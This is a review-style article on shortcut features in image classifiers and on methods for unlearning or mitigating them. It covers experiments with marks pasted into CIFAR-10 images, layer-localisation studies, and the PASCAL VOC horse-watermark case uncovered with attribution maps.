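# Removing shortcut features from image classifiers by unlearning, and how the consistency of the feature affects it

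## What a shortcut feature is and what it means to unlearn one

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cow" or "melanoma". It learns from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output agrees with the labels. Some of the features the network comes to rely on are *core features*, which are part of what the label means, like the body of the cow. A *shortcut feature*, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Unlearning means removing something that a network learned in training. How far it can remove a shortcut feature seems to depend on how consistent the feature is, and "consistent" has several meanings.

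*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses cows as an example. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network that detects grass gets most cow photographs right but fails on a cow on a beach. A network can also make the opposite error and label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

Researchers use many names for the same failure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They complain that researchers mostly cite work published under their own term. One of their examples is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

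### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights that make the average error on the training set as small as possible. For n images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f$ and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the answer gets worse, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This sum has no term for whether the classifier detects the cow itself. A grass detector and a cow detector do equally well on every image that contains both, and few or no images contain only one of the two.

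In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images that always had the stars at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when location no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance. Testing on images from the same source as the training set cannot reveal this kind of shortcut, because the shortcut works on those images too.

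This explains why a network *can* use the shortcut, but not why it so often uses the shortcut more than the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues point to the usual loss function, which provides little pressure to learn more once the network has a simple predictor, and to the training algorithm, which favours simple functions. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, ran a controlled test of this idea by separating a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture held a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried information about the label. A ResNet-18, a common image network of modest size, relied on the larger shape more than a statistically optimal classifier would have, even when the larger shape was less predictive.

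Hermann and colleagues also analysed the trade-off between a feature's scale and its predictivity in a simplified two-layer network with two features. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature i, and let $\mu_i$ be a quantity that rises with its predictivity. Under several approximations, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A feature with half the $\mu$ therefore dominates if its scale is more than twice as large. A purely linear network does not have this bias. In real photographs, the background usually covers more of the frame than the object does. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, classification improved for birds in misleading surroundings.

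### Three things that "consistent" can mean

The *co-occurrence rate* is the share of a class's training images that contain the shortcut feature. *Constancy of appearance* is how similar the feature looks from one image to the next, and *constancy of position* is how consistently it appears in the same part of the frame. A feature can have one kind of constancy without the other. For example, a logo may look the same in every image but appear in different places, while grass is usually at the bottom of the frame but varies in appearance.

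Papers tend to report the co-occurrence rate, or something close to it, and rely on readers to know the dataset for other details of the shortcut feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran experiments at a correlation of 95% on two datasets, Waterbirds and Dominoes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water, so its shortcut feature is a landscape that varies from image to image. Each Dominoes image has two small pictures, one above the other, and the shortcut feature is a handwritten 0 or 1 that always fills the top half. Although the correlation is the same in both experiments, a black rectangle could cover up the digit but not the landscapes.

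A feature's predictivity for a class depends not only on its co-occurrence rate with that class but also on how often it appears in the other classes. For example, if every cow photograph and every horse photograph has a date stamp, the stamp's co-occurrence rate with cows is 100%, but it doesn't help a classifier tell cows from horses.

The effect of a feature's position on learning depends on the type of network. The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, with separate weights for every place in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have taken that shortcut. For most image classifiers, a fixed position probably matters less to what the network learns than to how easily a person can find and cover the feature.

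### A class of 1,000 images

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows, and some of them carry a small white date stamp that appears on no other class. (The numbers are invented.)

If 200 of the 1,000 cow photographs carry the stamp, it is easy to remove the shortcut by deleting those 200 and training a new network on the remaining 800 together with all the other classes. This keeps the stamp out of the training data but loses a fifth of the cow photographs. If all 1,000 carry the stamp, the same procedure deletes every cow, and the new network cannot recognise cows at all. If 950 carry it, the procedure still removes the stamp but leaves only 50 cow photographs, and a network trained on so few will probably be poor at recognising cows.

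But the stamp looks the same every time and sits in the same corner, so someone could paint over that corner in all 1,000 photographs and train the classifier again. The paint would hide hardly any of the cows, and the method would work the same way whether 200 photographs carry the stamp or all of them do.

If the feature is grass instead of a stamp, deletion still works just as well at 20%, because it needs only a list of images and no description of the feature. At 100% deletion still fails, and painting over a corner, which would remove the stamp, doesn't remove the grass. Someone would have to cut each cow out of its background by hand or trust a program to do it.

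A high co-occurrence rate may therefore make a shortcut feature harder to remove, because it leaves few of the clean images that deletion relies on, but a constant appearance may help by making the feature easier to isolate and mask. Many real shortcut features have both properties, such as a stamp that one camera puts on every image. An experiment that compares a "consistent" feature with an "inconsistent" one without separating these properties could find no difference because their effects cancel out.

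This hypothesis is about trained networks, so arithmetic on a made-up dataset cannot confirm it. One reason to doubt it is that a mark that always looks the same may also be easier for the network to extract. The network would then depend on it more heavily to begin with, and there would be more to remove. Hermann and colleagues varied the size of features and how deeply they were encoded, but not how constant their appearance was, so settling this would require experiments on particular features.

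### What there is to unlearn, and how

Most research on machine unlearning is about removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained network, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their photographs. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. The *forget set* holds the training images whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* holds the rest. *Exact retraining* means training a new network from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the usual standard because a network that was not trained on the forget set cannot be influenced by it. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so there is a large literature on *approximate unlearning*, which uses less computation to change the trained network so that it resembles the retrained one.

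Cadet and colleagues' definitions assume that the forget set is much smaller than the training set. In a training set of a million images, the 1,000 stamped cows may meet this condition and still make up an entire class. The usual check on success, a membership inference attack, is also poorly suited to shortcut features. It uses the network's behaviour to infer whether a given photograph was in the training data. A network could pass this check for 200 deleted cow photographs and still recognise cows by grass, if the other 800 also show grass.

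The target of unlearning can also be a feature, such as a date stamp. The network should then stop responding to the stamp, or stop representing it at all, regardless of which images it came from. Removing a date stamp loses nothing useful, but removing grass may do considerable harm, because a classifier with a class called "meadow" needs to detect grass.

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, describe a narrower target, *association unlearning*, which removes the learned link between a label and an attribute. The network stops using grass as evidence for "cow" but keeps its representation of cows and its ability to detect grass. They divide images into *aligned images*, where the shortcut feature points to the right label (a cow on grass), and *conflicting images*, where it points to a wrong one (a cow on a beach, if beaches are associated with another class).

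One way to unlearn a shortcut is to delete the affected images and retrain. Another is to keep the images but rebalance them and retrain, for instance by giving the conflicting ones more weight. With 950 stamped cows and 50 clean ones, each clean cow would need 19 times the weight of a stamped one for the two groups to count equally. A third way is to edit the trained network, as most approximate unlearning algorithms do. Some other editing methods look for a *concept direction*, a direction in a layer's activations (the values that the layer computes for an image) that separates images with the feature from images without it. They then suppress whatever lies along that direction. A single method can remove more than one target. Deleting every stamped image removes the examples, the feature and the association, provided the stamp occurs nowhere else, which makes deletion attractive when the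 co-occurrence rate is low.

### GroupDRO, DFR and JTT

Three methods recur as points of comparison. Lu and Ji class them as shortcut mitigation rather than unlearning because the methods do not specify anything to forget.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average in ordinary training with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues sort the training images into groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and look for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

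$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\left[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\right],$$

the average loss in whichever group is doing worst. In practice the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises it where the loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the group that the image came from. This requires an attribute label for every training image. It also requires a strong penalty on large weights, or an early stop to training, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly, and then no group has any loss left for the maximum to act on. In a comparison where Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with GroupDRO.

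Deep feature reweighting (DFR) relies on the observation that a network that classifies birds by the background has often learned features of the bird too. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer, which turns features into scores for each label. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which all groups are equally large, and leave the earlier layers unchanged. This raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, object that a network can discard a key attribute before the last layer. They fit the new classifier on features from all layers and report better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

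In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first network briefly, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a second network with those images counted several times. A briefly trained network should have learned the shortcut and little else, so many of its mistakes should be on images that conflict with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the hardest group made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes, and JTT raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6% to 86.7%. The method needs no attribute labels on the training images, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation images to choose its settings. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, without those labels, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5%.

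These figures come from three papers with three different baselines, so they are not a reliable way to rank the methods. Kirichenko and colleagues list all three methods in one table, but their GroupDRO and JTT entries match the earlier publications to the decimal, so the table appears to be compiled from separate experiments. Lu and Ji trained all the methods under one protocol. On Waterbirds they got 11.8% for ordinary training, 30.3% for JTT, 64.0% for GroupDRO and 81.3% for DFR, all well below the published values.

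A co-occurrence rate of 100% in every class is a problem for all three methods. Some of GroupDRO's groups have no images. JTT looks for conflicting images among the network's mistakes, and there are none. DFR can still work if the balanced images come from somewhere else and the network has learned the core feature without needing it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks do learn it, using Dominoes images in which the label depended on the bottom picture and the top digit agreed with it in every training image. The trained networks got 0% of the worst group right. When the bottom picture was another digit or an item of clothing, a logistic regression on the networks' frozen features could still recover it with high accuracy. It could not when the bottom picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1. So the network trained on the 1,000 stamped cows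 may well contain a usable representation of a cow that doesn't affect its answers. If it does, an edit to the network could draw on that representation, whereas deletion would leave no cow images to train on.

### How to tell whether it worked

Average accuracy is close to useless for this purpose. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds that scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the combination of label y and attribute a where the network does worst:

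$$\min_{(y,a)} \mathrm{Acc}(y,a).$$

This measure shows whether the network currently makes the mistakes that the shortcut would produce, but not whether the network still contains the shortcut. A low value can have other causes. Liu and colleagues found that their first network also made disproportionately many mistakes on waterbirds over water, where the background suggests the correct label. They suspect this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set. The measure also depends on the smallest group, which in the Waterbirds training set is waterbirds on land, with 56 images. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models becomes unreliable when conflicting images are this scarce in the validation data too.

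A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a network's frozen activations to test whether a feature can still be read from them. The Dominoes result above came from a probe for the core feature, but a probe can also test for the shortcut. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, though Lu and Ji stress that this doesn't mean the network uses it. For example, DFR leaves every layer below the last unchanged, so a probe on the features that feed the last layer must read the background exactly as well after DFR as before, however much the worst-group accuracy has improved. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

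An *attribution map* scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction, and is usually shown as a heat map. It needs no attribute labels and, unlike the other measures, can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. It works best when the shortcut feature occupies its own region of the image, like a stamp in a corner. If the shortcut is the colour or texture of the object itself, the map highlights the object, just as it would if the classifier were not using a shortcut. Even for a stamp, a map that no longer highlights it may not prove that the stamp has lost its influence.

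The most direct evidence comes from a *paired test*, which runs the classifier on every test image with and without the feature and compares the answers. Lu and Ji did this with photographs of skin lesions. They added date stamps to the training images, more often to melanomas than to other lesions, and then counted how often the classifier labelled other lesions as melanoma when they were stamped. Only the stamp differs within a pair, so any change in the answer is due to the stamp. The test covers only the versions of the feature that the experimenter inserts, and it needs a feature that can be added or removed cleanly, which is hard when the feature is a landscape. Even a clean removal can mislead, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out for Dominoes. Blacking out the top half removes the digit, but the blank square has few white pixels, like a handwritten 1, so the network may treat it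 as a weak sign of that class.

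## A mark pasted into CIFAR-10 images: frequency, position and form

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as dog, frog and ship, each 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers who study shortcuts often paste an artificial mark into these images because they can then choose how often the mark appears, where it goes and what it looks like. (Attackers do something similar to make a network misbehave, which is known as data poisoning.) Most of these experiments study how a network learns a mark or how to stop it from learning one, and few try to remove the mark from a network that has already learned it.

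### A three-pixel line and a noise mask

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, for all 45 pairs of classes. In each experiment, 30% of the training images in each class carried a shortcut feature. The "local" shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The "global" shortcut was a faint mask of random noise over the whole image, with a different mask for each class.

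Dagaev and colleagues generated each noise mask once and added the same mask to every marked image of the class, so both shortcuts were constant in appearance and position. They differed in how much of the image they covered and how visible they were, so the comparison is not between a consistent feature and a variable one.

After ordinary training, a ResNet-56 did very well on aligned images and badly on conflicting ones, where each mark appeared on the other class. This happened with both shortcuts, even though 70% of the training images had no mark and the network had to use other features to classify them.

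The remedy that Dagaev and colleagues propose uses a second network that is too simple to learn much besides the shortcut. It has a single convolutional layer with four small filters, and then a layer that turns their output into scores. They train this small network first and give each training image the weight

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where p is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label. An image that the small network finds easy therefore gets a weight near zero. They then rescale the weights within each batch of images so that they add up to one, and train the main network on the weighted images. The main network's accuracy came out similarly high on aligned, conflicting and unmarked images.

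Dagaev and colleagues also tested whether the weights could be used to identify the marked images. Given only an image's weight, a logistic regression distinguished marked from unmarked images with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the noise mask. When the weights came from a full-size network, accuracy was 70%, the same as labelling every image unmarked. Whether the mark covered three pixels or the whole image therefore made little difference to this method. The small network could detect both marks, probably because each was the same every time.

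When the two classes are easy to tell apart, like frogs and ships, the small network may learn some of the real difference between them. The weights then suppress useful images along with the marked ones.

The method's success should also depend on the co-occurrence rate. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, suspect that it may fail when many images carry the mark. This could happen because of the rescaling step. Suppose that marked images get a weight of 0.02 and unmarked ones 0.4 (invented numbers). In a batch of 100 images with 30 marked, the marked images make up about 2% of the total weight. With 95 marked, they make up about half, and the five unmarked images make up the rest. With all 100 marked, every image has the same weight after rescaling, so the method is the same as ordinary training.

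### Changing the share of marked images

Dagaev and colleagues used only one co-occurrence rate, whereas Bacha and George (2025) used 17, from 0% to 100%, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They took three CIFAR-10 classes (dog, ship and automobile), pasted a coloured square into the lower right corner of some dog images, and trained a small convolutional network from scratch at each rate. They tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with it.

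As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the networks soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but they kept recognising dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

The difference makes sense given the training set. No ship or automobile in it carried the square, so at any rate above zero, a training image with the square was certain to be a dog. Raising the rate left the square equally reliable as a sign of a dog, but reduced the number of dogs that the network had to recognise without it. The network can still recognise dogs without the square as long as it trained on enough of them to learn a dog's own features. A researcher who tests for the shortcut only on clean dogs would therefore miss it at most rates, and could also conclude that an unlearning method had worked when the same test would have shown no problem before unlearning.

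Bacha and George also traced the mistakes back to the training data. For a test image and a training image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the direction in which a small change in the weights would raise the loss fastest. They scored the pair by

$$S = \cos\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{test}}),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z^{\text{train}})\right).$$

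A negative score means that training further on one image would make the network do worse on the other. Bacha and George then computed which pixels of the training image affected this score most. In the ten most harmful training images for ships with the square, the share of the most influential pixels that lay inside the square grew with the co-occurrence rate. This agrees with the accuracy results, though it concerns how strongly the network learned the square, which they did not try to remove.

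### Availability, and why three pixels can be enough

A three-pixel line covers 0.3% of a CIFAR-10 image, yet it can affect a classifier's prediction more than the animal or vehicle pictured. One likely reason is the line's high availability, meaning that a network can extract it easily.

Hermann and colleagues control availability in two ways in their synthetic data. One is amplification, which multiplies the feature by a constant before adding it to the input:

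$$e_i = \alpha_i w_i z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of the feature, $w_i$ is a random direction in the input and $\alpha_i$ is the amplification. Repeating a feature in many places has the same effect as making it larger. The other method, nesting, passes the feature through several layers of a random network, so the classifier has to undo more steps to recover it.

In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut feature 64 times as much as a slightly more predictive core feature, and found that deeper networks relied on the shortcut more heavily. They also shifted how much networks relied on real backgrounds by removing patches of the background, adding noise to it or changing its fine detail, none of which changed how well the background predicted the bird.

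Both of Dagaev and colleagues' marks can be highly available on Hermann and colleagues' account. The line is tiny, but a network can read its colour directly from the pixels. The noise mask is faint at every pixel, but a network can add up the evidence from all 1,024 of them. The small network that found both marks had no nonlinear step before its final scores, so neither mark can have needed much processing to detect. Hermann and colleagues did not test these marks, so this is an inference from combining the two studies.

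Availability also depends on the network. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) compared convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate), using artificial shortcuts linked to the class by their position and intensity. Convolutional networks with a low learning rate were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut. Vision transformers made almost no use of the real content of the images, especially if they had no built-in information about where each patch came from. So a result about position from one type of network may not hold for another.

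### A handwritten digit in the corner

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied both the frequency and the visibility of a mark in one experiment. They blended a 10×10-pixel handwritten digit into the upper left corner of each CIFAR-10 image. In the clean version of the data, the digit is random. In the skewed version, each image has a probability of either 15/16 or 127/128 of getting the digit assigned to its class, and otherwise keeps its random digit. The handwriting differs from image to image, so this mark looks less constant than a coloured line.

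They tested every network on clean data, where the digit does not help them classify the images. The table gives the extra error, in percentage points, of networks trained on skewed data compared with those trained on clean data. All the networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Network | Faint digit, 15/16 | Faint digit, 127/128 | Strong digit, 15/16 | Strong digit, 127/128 |
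|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (vision transformer) | 2.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| VGG-11 | 10.2 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 45.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 |

Raising the frequency from 15/16 to 127/128, or from 94% to 99%, cuts the number of exceptions by a factor of eight. In a class of 5,000 training images, about 312 keep a random digit at the lower frequency and about 39 at the higher one. With this change, the extra error rose by a factor of between two and three in every network. Making the digit three times as strong had an effect of about the same size. Neither change altered the digit's position.

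Unlike the square on the dogs, Tsoy and Konstantinov's digits also appear on images of other classes, so a higher frequency makes the digit a more reliable sign of the class as well as more common within it.

### Which layers learn the mark

Tsoy and Konstantinov mainly wanted to find out which layers were responsible for the extra error. They asked what would have happened if some layers had learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. Comparing the weights of a clean network and a skewed network would not show which layers were responsible, because two networks can differ in many ways that don't affect their answers.

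Two networks are trained side by side, the first only on clean images. The second shares some of its layers with the first, and those layers learn only from the clean images. Its remaining layers learn from skewed copies of the same images. Both groups of layers get the same amount of training and can adapt to each other during it, so only the data differs. A reverse version trains the shared layers on skewed data and the rest on clean data.

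This gives two measures. Suppose that a network consists of a feature extractor f and a final classifier c. *Spurious feature encoding* compares two classifiers that both learned from skewed data, one on top of a skewed extractor and one on top of a clean extractor:

$$\mathrm{er}(c^{s}, f^{s}) - \mathrm{er}(c^{s,f^c}, f^{c}).$$

Here er is the error rate on clean test images, and the superscripts s and c mark skewed and clean training. The difference is the extra error that comes from the extractor making the shortcut easy to use. *Core feature forgetting* compares two classifiers that both learned from clean data:

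$$\mathrm{er}(c^{c,f^s}, f^{s}) - \mathrm{er}(c^{c}, f^{c}).$$

If the classifier on the skewed extractor still does worse, the extractor must have lost some of what it needed to recognise the object.

Tsoy and Konstantinov split each network into six blocks and moved the boundary between the two parts from one end of the network to the other. The next table shows how much each block added to the two measures, as a percentage of the total extra error, for the strong digit at a frequency of 127/128.

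| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| DeiT-Ti, encoding | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-Ti, forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |

In their summary, shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget core features. "Shallow" fits the transformer better than the convolutional networks. In ResNet-18, the fourth of six blocks contributes most to encoding, and in VGG-11 the fourth block accounts for 72% of it. But in all four networks, encoding happens in earlier layers than forgetting.

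Where a network encodes a shortcut also depends on the shortcut. In ResNet-18, the fifth block contributes 16% of the encoding for the digit, 35% for Waterbirds backgrounds and 65% for the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, the networks instead encoded backgrounds earlier than digits.

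### What this means for editing a single layer

If a single block were responsible for the whole shortcut, editing one layer would be enough to remove it. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by training one block on clean data and the other five on skewed data. No single clean block removed all of the extra error in any network. In ResNet-18, a clean fifth block removed 66% of it and a clean fourth block removed 46%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the blocks' contributions overlap.

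Training only the last layer of ResNet-18 on clean data, on top of layers trained on skewed data, removed about three quarters of the extra error. This fits the success of DFR, which also refits only the last layer. Taking the last layer from the clean network and training the earlier layers on skewed data removed less than 3% of the extra error, because the earlier layers learned to produce features that made the clean last layer give the shortcut's answers. An edit to the last layer might therefore work well at first but fail if someone trains the earlier layers further on marked images.

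The same experiment gives indirect evidence on how frequency affects removal. For DeiT-Ti with the strong digit, the extra error was 5.2 points at a frequency of 15/16 and 14.1 points at 127/128. Based on Tsoy and Konstantinov's percentages, training the last layer on clean data would reduce these errors to about 1.9 and 2.8 points. The more frequent shortcut did much more harm, but most of the additional harm was in the last layer, where it is easiest to undo. This comparison assumes a full set of clean training images, which tends to be unavailable when the co-occurrence rate is high. In networks trained from scratch, frequency also had much less effect on where the forgetting took place.

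Tsoy and Konstantinov then retrained networks on skewed data with a different learning rate in one or two blocks, or with all but one block frozen. Their two measures helped predict which of these changes would reduce the shortcut, but explained only 32% to 54% of the variation. They conclude that methods targeting particular layers should be specific to the dataset and architecture.

### Painting over small marks with a second network

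Müller and colleagues leave the classifier's layers alone and change the images. They put an image-editing network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens has two parts. One produces a map A with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which marks where to edit. The other produces a replacement image R. The classifier then receives

$$I' = A \cdot R + (1 - A) \cdot I,$$

which is the original image I wherever A is 0 and the replacement wherever A is 1.

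The two networks train against each other. The classifier learns to give the right label, and the lens learns to edit the image so that the classifier gets it wrong. An unrestricted lens could simply erase the whole image, so Müller and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the edit:

$$L_{\text{repr}} = \max(\rho, \bar{A}) - \rho,$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average of the map. The lens can edit a share ρ of the image for free and pays for anything beyond that. With such a small budget, it does best to edit the small area that helps the classifier most. If there is a shortcut in the corner, that is probably the corner.

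The percentages below show the method's accuracy on clean test images. The ImageNet experiments used greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Dataset and shortcut | Without the lens | With the lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no shortcut | 75.1 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9 | 69.0 |
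| ImageNet, no shortcut | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, one logo | 51.9 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet, text watermark across the image | 52.4 | 61.0 |

The lens dealt with both dots about equally well. It recoloured the dots when their colour revealed the class, and filled them in with background when their position did. It recovered much less accuracy with the watermark, even though Müller and colleagues had raised the free share from 5% for the logo to 10%.

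The penalty explains why size matters so much. Müller and colleagues multiply it by 15, so if the lens may repaint 10% of the image without penalty (ρ = 10%) but repaints half, the penalty adds 15 × 0.4 = 6 to its loss. A two-class classifier that only guesses has a loss of about 0.7. Raising ρ reduces the penalty on large edits, but then the lens can also paint over the bird. Of the values they tried on the position dot, about 2.5% worked best, which is roughly the dot's area, and accuracy fell when ρ was much larger. The method assumes that shortcuts are smaller than core features, so it would be risky where the core feature is itself a small spot.

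Dagaev and colleagues' noise mask also covered the whole image, and their weighting method handled it about as well as it handled the three-pixel line. The two studies used different images and tests, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a large shortcut is more of a problem for methods that have to paint over it than for methods that only have to detect which images contain it.

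The lens may also leave the shortcut in the classifier. Early in their work, Müller and colleagues found that once the lens removed a mark, the classifier stopped using it, the lens then stopped removing it, and the mark came back. They fixed this by also training the classifier on the unedited image, so that it keeps using the shortcut. They tested on clean images, not images with a misleading dot. Without the lens, a classifier trained this way might well rely on the dot again.

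### Unlearning a mark after training

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) comes closest to directly testing whether unlearning removes a pasted mark. The paper describes an 8×8-pixel red square in the top left corner of half of the CIFAR-10 bird images. The forget set is all the birds with the square, and the retain set is everything else. The starting model is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the marked data.

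The experiment compares five unlearning methods. The first retrains on the retain set. The second, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. The third uses the retain set to train a small add-on to the last convolutional block. The fourth, SCRUB, starts from the biased network and uses the retrained one as a teacher. The fifth, FMD, uses copies of the images with the red square masked out. The first four require only a record of which images contain the square, while FMD also requires the square's position.

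This design can show which method works best on one mark, but not how the answer depends on the mark, because the square's size, colour, position and co-occurrence rate are fixed. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) also tests deletion on a visual shortcut, blue or green borders on CIFAR-100 images, but does not vary these properties one at a time either.

We found no study that varies the mark's co-occurrence rate, appearance and position separately and applies the same unlearning methods to each version. The CIFAR-10 experiments give fairly good evidence that a more frequent or more visible mark has a stronger influence on what a network learns. They give much weaker evidence on whether such a mark is harder to remove, and almost none on whether it matters that the mark always looks the same, because no experiment compared a constant mark with a changing one while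 keeping everything else fixed.

Such a test would take little compute on images this small, but as with the stamped cows, a higher co-occurrence rate leaves fewer clean images. If unlearning did worse on birds at a rate of 95% than at 50%, the cause could be a stronger shortcut or too few clean birds. Every version could instead keep 250 clean birds, with 250 marked birds added for a rate of 50% and 4,750 for a rate of 95%. The total number of birds would then differ between versions, so the experiment would also need a control with the same numbers of birds and no mark.

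## The copyright tag on horse photographs: removing one direction from the model

Unlike the marks that researchers added to the CIFAR-10 images, the copyright tag on horse photographs got into its dataset by accident. The dataset, PASCAL VOC 2007, contains 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object, taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Researchers used it for several years to compare image classifiers. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), many of the horse pictures carried a copyright watermark, which neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed for many years.

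### How attribution maps exposed the tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this dataset. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. Average precision on horses was 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the deep network, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

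Lapuschkin and colleagues then computed attribution maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score for "horse" and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share that unit j received. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the original score.

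The deep network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, where the tag was. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

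Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, always at the bottom or bottom left. As with Bacha and George's coloured square, a classifier learned the shortcut despite the low co-occurrence rate. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the Fisher vector model was vulnerable partly because it computes separate features for different regions of the image, which makes a mark in a constant position easy to use. The deep network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The two models differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered more.

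### Searching a whole dataset

Finding the tag this way requires someone to look through the maps one at a time. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, groups the maps automatically. It computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks each map to a small grid, and links it to the few maps that resemble it most. If W is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each map, then

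$$L = D - W$$

has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of maps that has no links to the others. Real groups are rarely that separate, so the usual sign is a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then looks at examples from each group.

For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained tagged photographs, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape. These two were probably separate because the format changes where the tag falls on the grid. This method should therefore find a mark more easily when its position is constant. Clustering the photographs themselves, instead of the maps, did not reveal the tag.

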